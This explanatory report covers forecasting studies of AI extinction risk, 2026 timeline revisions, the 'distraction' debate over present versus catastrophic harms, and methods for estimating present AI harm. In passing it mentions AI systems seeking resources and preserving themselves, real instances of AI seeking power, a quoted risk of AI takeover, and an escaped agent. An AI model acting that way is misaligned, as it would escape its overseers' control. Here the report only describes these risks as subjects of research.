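The best question in the study should therefore close about one percentage point of a gap of nearly 23, and most of that comes from the case where nothing alarming happens and Yael becomes slightly less worried. A yes would move the median sceptic a long way, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a yes only 1% likely. Forecasts as low as the sceptics' make large expected changes impossible. By the averaging rule, someone who saw more than a one-in-ten chance of later going above 1% would already have to be above 0.1%.

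The weak questions are more surprising, because many people argue about them as if they mattered. Six, including those on faster US economic growth and mandatory government testing, had no value of information for the median person in either group. The two groups disagreed widely about whether Washington would require testing, 80% against 10%, but neither median participant would have changed their view of the risk if they had learned the answer.

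Some questions may have scored badly because of their wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and preserve themselves whatever their final goal. Yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this tendency had no value for the median participant in either group. One concerned participant said the tendency would not be hard to demonstrate, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

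Forecasts of how likely catastrophe would be if some event happened are also ambiguous. New safety rules might lower the risk, but their adoption might also be a sign that something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such signals into account, so the answers don't show whether participants thought a policy would help. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that powerful AI had arrived.

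Each group would learn most from the views of people on its own side. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known safety researchers would halve their estimates. The groups differed most on how informative this second question was, because seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their own estimates at all. People may reasonably trust those whose judgement they know, but a research programme built on expert surveys will persuade only readers who already trust the experts.

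Apart from their own peers, the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, and also about war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real instances of AI seeking power. Evidence that settles one group's doubts would therefore often not affect the other's.

These rankings come from only 11 people on each side. When FRI repeatedly resampled its data to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few questions reliably kept their places. FRI also didn't ask how people would react to several surprising events happening together, which may be how people change their minds.

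### The same harms on a different schedule

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered the years after 2100 and disasters besides extinction. FRI asked about a wider set of disasters that included AI halving the human population and AI pushing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these happening over the next thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

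The two groups differed over when such a disaster might happen. The concerned group's median probabilities were 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought this would take longer because robots would lag behind software, a long tail of tasks would still need people, and societies might choose not to deploy what they had built.

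So "sceptic" in this study doesn't mean someone who thinks AI is harmless. One sceptic called a 1% risk high. Another thought policy should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high. These two would agree with the concerned group on priorities for the same reason that A and B agree after a yes, which is that everyone's estimate is high enough to lead to the same choice. But a sceptic who expects trouble only after 2100 could still say that present harms should come first and that there is time to prepare for the rest.

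### Trees of questions and repeated surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also has a conditional-trees project, which deals with combinations of events. It uses AI experts' forecasts to build a branching set of probabilities, chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk. In a summary of the adversarial collaboration, FRI says it wants to combine the two projects.

Adviser B's case shows why the branches matter. Suppose the test result is yes and B's estimate rises to 5.5%. A further question now becomes relevant, perhaps whether companies can reliably shut such a model down. B thinks there is a 30% chance that they cannot, which would raise the estimate to 16%, and a 70% chance that they can, which would return it to 1%. B would join A in choosing catastrophe work after the test alone, but would go back to present harms on learning that companies can shut the model down.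 A survey that covered only the test would miss this second change, while one that asked about shutdown and ignored the test would raise the question before it mattered much to B.

The institute says it had hoped to find stronger cruxes and invites readers to propose some. But it thinks that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer in expectation, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

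FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers about what they expect from AI. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* reports that the panel expected much slower progress towards superintelligence than company leaders had promised. By surveying the same people repeatedly, researchers can see when forecasts change without relying on people's unreliable memories of what they used to think.

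### When the forecasts came due

The 2023 sceptics had come from an earlier FRI project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not bring the two sides materially closer. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when any embarrassment for being wrong is decades away.

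Some of the short-term questions now have answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI test results.

| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
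| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction, for two reasons. The four results are closely related, since one mistake about how fast language models would improve could account for all of them. The same experts were also too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50.

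Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term danger and found correlations close to zero. Participants in the most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The argument therefore can't be settled in the most convenient way, by adopting the long-term views of whoever predicts the near future best. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, when FRI will be able to repeat the comparison over eight years instead of three.

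### Who changed their forecasts in 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a model released within weeks had already reached about 12 hours, and judged her January forecasts much too conservative. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart.

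In October, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18. This weakens the case for discounting company leaders' forecasts because they differ from those of ordinary experts.

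The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, has revised its forecasts several times, to both later and earlier dates. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* covers a revision to later dates at the end of December 2025. Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo then said "around 2030", and the group's model forecast superintelligence for 2034. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

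The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than keep the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a new estimate from METR of how much AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

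Others changed their views too. On 19 November Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #194*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Thezvi takes the possibility of an upheaval in 2027 seriously, but thinks people have now revised too far, partly to make up for having revised too little before. He also warns readers not to dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passes without one, because events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time.

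Most of these revisions came from people who already expected rapid change, so they probably widen the gap that FRI measured. The timing of AI progress is also only one part of the sceptics' case. If very capable AI arrived early, that would undermine the argument that 2100 is too soon for disaster, but a sceptic could still believe that killing everyone is hard or that safeguards will work. FRI's sceptics said that a change of mind among superforecasters would move them most, but superforecasters who underestimated AI progress need not raise their estimates of extinction risk.

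### An evening at Harvard

Eighty hours of reading and argument moved FRI's median sceptic by 0.02 percentage points. A single evening can move some people much further. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event.

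Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median jumped from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

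Most of the change came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions from, but the pattern fits the FRI study, whose participants already had settled positions and knew the other side's arguments. Arguments have the most effect on people hearing them for the first time, which may be why each side of the AI debate finds the public easier to persuade than its opponents.

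The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their initial estimate was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, although their responses were anonymous. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who reported the results. Above all, a change in people's estimates is not evidence that the new estimates are better.

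Kestin and Soares also measured views on priorities. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and afterwards 96% did. The word "alongside" let people agree without giving up any other priority, so a near-term advocate could agree and still want Congress to deal with fraud and biased software first. To find out whether the event changed anyone's ranking, the survey would have needed a question that made people divide a fixed budget between extinction risk and near-term harms.

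## Whether attention to one set of risks takes it from the other

Near-term advocates often say that even sincere talk of extinction does damage because it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

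### Three claims in one word

"Distraction" can mean any of three things:

- people who hear about extinction become less worried about bias, fraud or lost jobs
- legislators who take up extinction spend fewer hearings, bills and votes on present harms
- funders and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on catastrophic risks instead

Each is a claim about what would have happened without the warnings, so a falling share of attention is not enough to prove it. Suppose a legislature holds ten AI hearings one year, eight of them on present harms, and 30 the next year, 12 of them on present harms. The share falls from 80% to 40%, but present harms get four more hearings. The warnings about extinction have distracted the legislature only if it would have held more than 12 hearings on present harms without them.

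Claiming that one risk matters more than another is also different from claiming that attention to it distracts from the other. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) recounts that when Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark was ranking the risks, and his answer doesn't show whether hearing such remarks leads people to scrutinise surveillance less.

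### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 US participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 from the US.

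Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

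Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

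| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
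| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction, and in Study 1 they made people more worried about immediate harms as well. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, and it just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Study 3's estimate and its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

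Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Two features of the design limit what it can show, even about public opinion. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise every rating, whereas setting priorities requires choosing between risks. And by 2024 the participants, including the control group, had lived through a year of prominent extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines rather than of the whole debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

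### Which messages people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 US adults to find out which were most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

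Jobs scored highest and children second. The three messages about children also scored most consistently, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the mental health average.

This result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that the public takes present harms more seriously, but the study did not test whether reading about extinction made the messages about jobs less compelling. The scores are relative, so the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade some people, and the study did not count actual petitions or calls to representatives. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to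 retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for a foundation, a communications agency and a think tank, and they aim to build support for regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because extinction doesn't mobilise people. If long-term advocates follow that advice, their campaigns will draw more attention to present harms.

### Newspapers and parliaments

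Survey experiments can't test the claims about legislators or about money and talent. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a committee has limited time, and hours it spends on loss of control can't go to hiring software. Legislators also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and events, so their agenda can change while public opinion stays the same. The participants in these experiments were not awarding grants or choosing research topics.

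Studies of what newspapers print and what legislators talk about come closer to testing whether attention to one set of risks takes it from the other. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using the language model GPT-4o, it found 16,312 that described negative impacts of AI and sorted the impacts into categories, allowing an article to fall into more than one.

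| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,200 articles. Even if each had displaced an article about something else, present harms would still have dominated the coverage. But the figures combine almost three years, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms fell when the extinction warnings began. They also don't distinguish a front-page story from a paragraph on page 20. People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's classifications found that about 15% were clearly wrong.

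In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches about AI and automation rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two shares shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%. This threefold rise took place over the same years in which extinction became a mainstream topic.

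That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction claim, although not all speeches about work are about harm. Of the responses to AI that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to support adoption and investment, 21.8% to regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate people who lose out.

Until recently, few members of the US Congress spoke up about the risk of human extinction from AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* used a language model at the start of 2026 to look up every member's public statements. It found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, and only about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously. Roughly a third of those 20 were mainly worried about losing a race with China. The scores are noisy, as the author says, and statements are not votes, but so small a group could hardly have pushed present harms off the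 agenda.

An earlier analysis of 28 hearings suggests movement in the opposite direction. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), lawmakers began 2023 discussing a new federal AI agency and ended it discussing specific harms and their remedies. Chamber of Progress is a coalition with corporate partners in the technology industry, which has an interest in Congress dropping the idea of a new regulator.

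Promoting AI may draw more of legislators' attention away from other AI risks than concern about extinction does. In March 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", which Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes as a deliberate turn from doomsday scenarios to uses in health care and manufacturing. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that US state committees also wrote about risks in far less depth than benefits. On health, 63% of the committees covered benefits and 47% covered risks.

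Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Some participants called alternative forms of regulation infeasible or even anti-American. If present harms get too little time, the cause could be industry influence rather than discussion of extinction.

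### Researchers and grants

Research papers give the strongest support for the idea that attention has moved. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten major AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. The share on AI safety, which covers misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it. Silva describes this as safety "overshadowing" ethics.

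But the conferences were also growing, from 6,946 papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. Even if ethics' share of papers had fallen from the top of its range to the bottom, the number of ethics papers would have doubled, from about 490 to about 1,000. Safety grew from about 35 papers to about 1,290, an increase that is less than a tenth of the growth in all papers. Safety researchers could have come from the rest of machine learning rather than from ethics. Ethics might also have grown faster without them, but yearly totals can't show whether it would have.

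Silva's analysis of the papers' content is more worrying for near-term advocates. Only 11% of safety papers discuss direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Race comes up in eight of the 2,182 safety papers and is the main subject of none. Funders would be mistaken to assume that safety research will also cover discrimination.

The two communities also seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides. Most of that figure comes from the structure of the network, since it was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

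AI ethics and AI safety can be separate fields without one drawing researchers from the other. Separation might even make such moves less likely, since people rarely move into a field where they know nobody. A better test would follow individuals, counting how many of those who had published on AI ethics by 2022 had switched to safety by 2026. Researchers could compare that number with how many switched to unrelated topics and how many moved from safety to ethics.

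There is less evidence on funding. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points out that past grant programmes, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, went mainly to technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. But OpenAI might not otherwise have spent that money on work to reduce discrimination.

Some funding for work on present harms grew after the warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These grants went from one donor to two organisations, so they show only that the warnings did not cause a general collapse in funding.

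Government budgets are harder to assign to either set of risks. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package with at least $55 million for NIST's work on measuring AI, and up to $10 million for the federal centre that tests AI models and develops standards. Staff could use either sum to study bias or dangerous capabilities. To test whether funding one set takes money from the other, researchers would have to classify individual grants and projects over several years, and nobody seems to have done this for AI.

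### Counting hearings and bills around the 2026 warnings

The September 2026 calls to slow AI development could be used to test the claim about legislators directly. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison, but the records are public. A research team could count hearings, committee votes on bills and floor votes about AI's present harms in the months before and after the calls, then compare the change with that for a topic unrelated to AI, such as drug prices.

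The team needs the comparison topic because Congress broke for the midterm elections soon afterwards. Suppose events on present harms fell from 12 to six while events on drug prices fell from 20 to ten. Both halved, so the election break could explain the whole change. If events on drug prices fell only to 15, a drop of a quarter, the team would expect nine events on present harms, and the shortfall of three would be evidence of distraction.

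The team would need to fix its categories before looking at the results. Existing trackers sometimes change theirs. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) had sections called "Consumer-Facing" and "Developers". By August, the 2026 edition had replaced them with "Civil Liberties and Consumer Protections" and "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers". American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists each bill's committee and status and would be a useful starting point, but the team should code the bills itself. Automatic searches also make mistakes. The unofficial list *Hearings* included a hearing about enlarging the Supreme Court because it picks up any committee with AI in its name.

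Committee votes and floor votes deserve more weight than new bills, because members can introduce bills easily but floor time is scarce, and the distraction claim is about scarce attention. Chamber leaders had already given some floor time to present harms. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, and that committees in both chambers held hearings on chatbots and children.

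The main difficulty with using September as a starting point is that an increase in bills on frontier AI could be a response to an actual incident, to lobbying or to the warnings. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill the same day to set up a testing framework for frontier models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass AI safety legislation.

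A weekly count of activity on present harms, starting in January 2026, would show whether it fell after July, after September or not at all. A new Congress begins in January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse, so the team should compare the first months of 2027 with the first months of 2025 rather than with the end of 2026.

### Policies that both sides can support

Some people think attention to either set of risks helps the other. Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the coalitions working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, despite being unwilling to work together. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of the most powerful models.

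*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI can contribute to existential risk without reaching human level, so discussions of that risk should include systems already in use. If this is right, regulating those systems would also serve a long-term purpose.

The clearest vote on an interest shared by near-term and long-term advocates came in summer 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Near-term advocates could welcome the result because states regulate deepfakes and automated decisions, and long-term advocates could welcome it because states can also regulate frontier developers. Some senators had neither reason in mind and objected to overriding the states on any subject.

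Both groups can also support independent audits, and rules like those in the 2026 laws on reporting and transparency. An auditor with access to a company's systems could look for discrimination or dangerous capabilities, and an incident database could record a wrongful arrest or an escaped agent. Roytburg and Miller suggest sharing research tools too. Methods that safety researchers develop to see how a model reaches its answers could help ethics researchers find out why lending software rejects certain applicants. Roytburg and Miller also propose benchmarks that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups of people fairly.

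The details of such a policy could still favour one side. Silva notes that most of AI companies' published safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. If auditors checked companies only against the companies' own frameworks, a law that both sides had supported would do little for people whom biased software turns down for jobs or loans.

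Researchers could check this by reading the audit reports and counting how many test for each kind of harm. It would count against the idea that the two concerns help each other if almost all the reports left out present harms, or if committee and floor votes on present harms dropped while those on the comparison topic did not. The most direct evidence against it would be a federal law on frontier models that overrode state protections against biased hiring or lending software, as a broad version of the FRONTIER Act could.

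## How much harm AI is causing now

Near-term advocates say that AI is already doing serious harm, and few long-term advocates deny it. The two groups disagree about how that harm compares with the danger from more capable systems, and making that comparison requires some idea of how much harm AI is doing now. News reports describe thousands of cases of fraud, sexual deepfakes and wrongful arrest, but they don't provide an estimate of the total harm.

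### What an estimate needs

An estimate of present harm needs four numbers:

- exposure: how many people, decisions or conversations an AI system reaches
- rate: the share of them in which harm occurs
- severity: how bad the harm is in each case
- counterfactual rate: the share in which the same harm would have occurred without AI

Net harm = exposure × (rate − counterfactual rate) × severity

Suppose a lender's software handles two million loan applications a year and wrongly refuses 3% of them, or 60,000. The software adds 20,000 wrong refusals if loan officers would have wrongly refused 2%, and prevents 20,000 if they would have wrongly refused 4%. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,000, the software costs applicants $20 million a year in the first case and saves them $20 million in the second.

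The gross figure of 60,000 still matters, since a lender that refuses someone because of their race has wronged them whatever a loan officer would have done. The net figure instead shows whether applicants would be better off if a law made the lender go back to loan officers.

### What incident databases count

The best-known records of AI harm are databases that people or software compile from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project to which volunteers send reports, had reached incident number 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to pick incidents out of a news feed. In early December its monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new German register that merges seven collections into 25,824 records,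 though one event may have several records.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that such counts depend on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of incidents people report. Growth in use could explain the whole rise. The paper's figures for ChatGPT imply that, if growth was steady, average weekly users rose by about 160%, from about 220 million in 2024 to 575 million in 2025.

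This doesn't show that AI became safer per user. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, so ChatGPT's user numbers are a poor measure of exposure to those systems. The share of incidents that newspapers report is also unknown.

The counts also depend on what the editors are working on. The AI Incident Database added about 360 incident numbers between the start of May and mid-November 2026, as many as in all of 2025. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating the clusters in one three-month batch as a measure of how often incidents happen. Kosovo's count jumped because reports of fake election videos had led Atherton to search the local press there and work backwards. The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

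Each entry counts once, regardless of severity. One entry concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Another concerns scammers who sent a Florida couple an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy to collect a fake vet's bill. Neither entry includes an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without AI, and romance scams succeeded before voice-changing software existed.

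Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case of AI harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. As an example of a harm that would probably never get through, they give a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country.

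*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report, almost all from English-language outlets. AI companies have fuller records of what their own systems do, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, but outsiders usually cannot see them. The few laws that require companies to report incidents mostly require them to tell regulators, not the public.

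### Estimating what two databases miss

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents of some kind, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database caught 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000:

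total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two databases together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both.

The method assumes that an incident listed in one database is no more likely than any other to be listed in the second. That is doubtful because both databases rely on the news, so both may include a chatbot's part in a teenager's death and miss a small fraud. The table splits the same 200, 150 and 30 incidents into prominent and obscure ones and applies the formula to each group.

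| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first database | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| In the second database | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| In both | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 80 | 3,300 | 3,380 |

The estimate more than triples, although the databases are the same. Errors can also make the estimate too high. If researchers missed ten more incidents that were in both databases under different titles, the true overlap would be 40, and the simple estimate would fall to 750.

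Statisticians use more elaborate versions of this method for human populations. In *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) combined three lists of deaths in Gaza from October 2023 to June 2024 and estimated a total of 59,441, about 26% more than the official count. They warn that the simple formula's assumptions rarely hold for people.

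Methods that rely on lists of incidents cannot count an incident that had no chance of being listed. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software scored them can't report it. To measure harms like that, researchers have to examine the AI systems themselves or survey a random sample of people.

### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for problems in 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The users had agreed to the release of their conversations, without their names, in return for free access. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the ones in the conversations, to judge whether each conversation had gone wrong and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

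It found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the user clearly signalled a problem, and the rest were mixed. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most failures. In one common type, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. Users objected most often in conversations about software, where many of them could spot a mistake.

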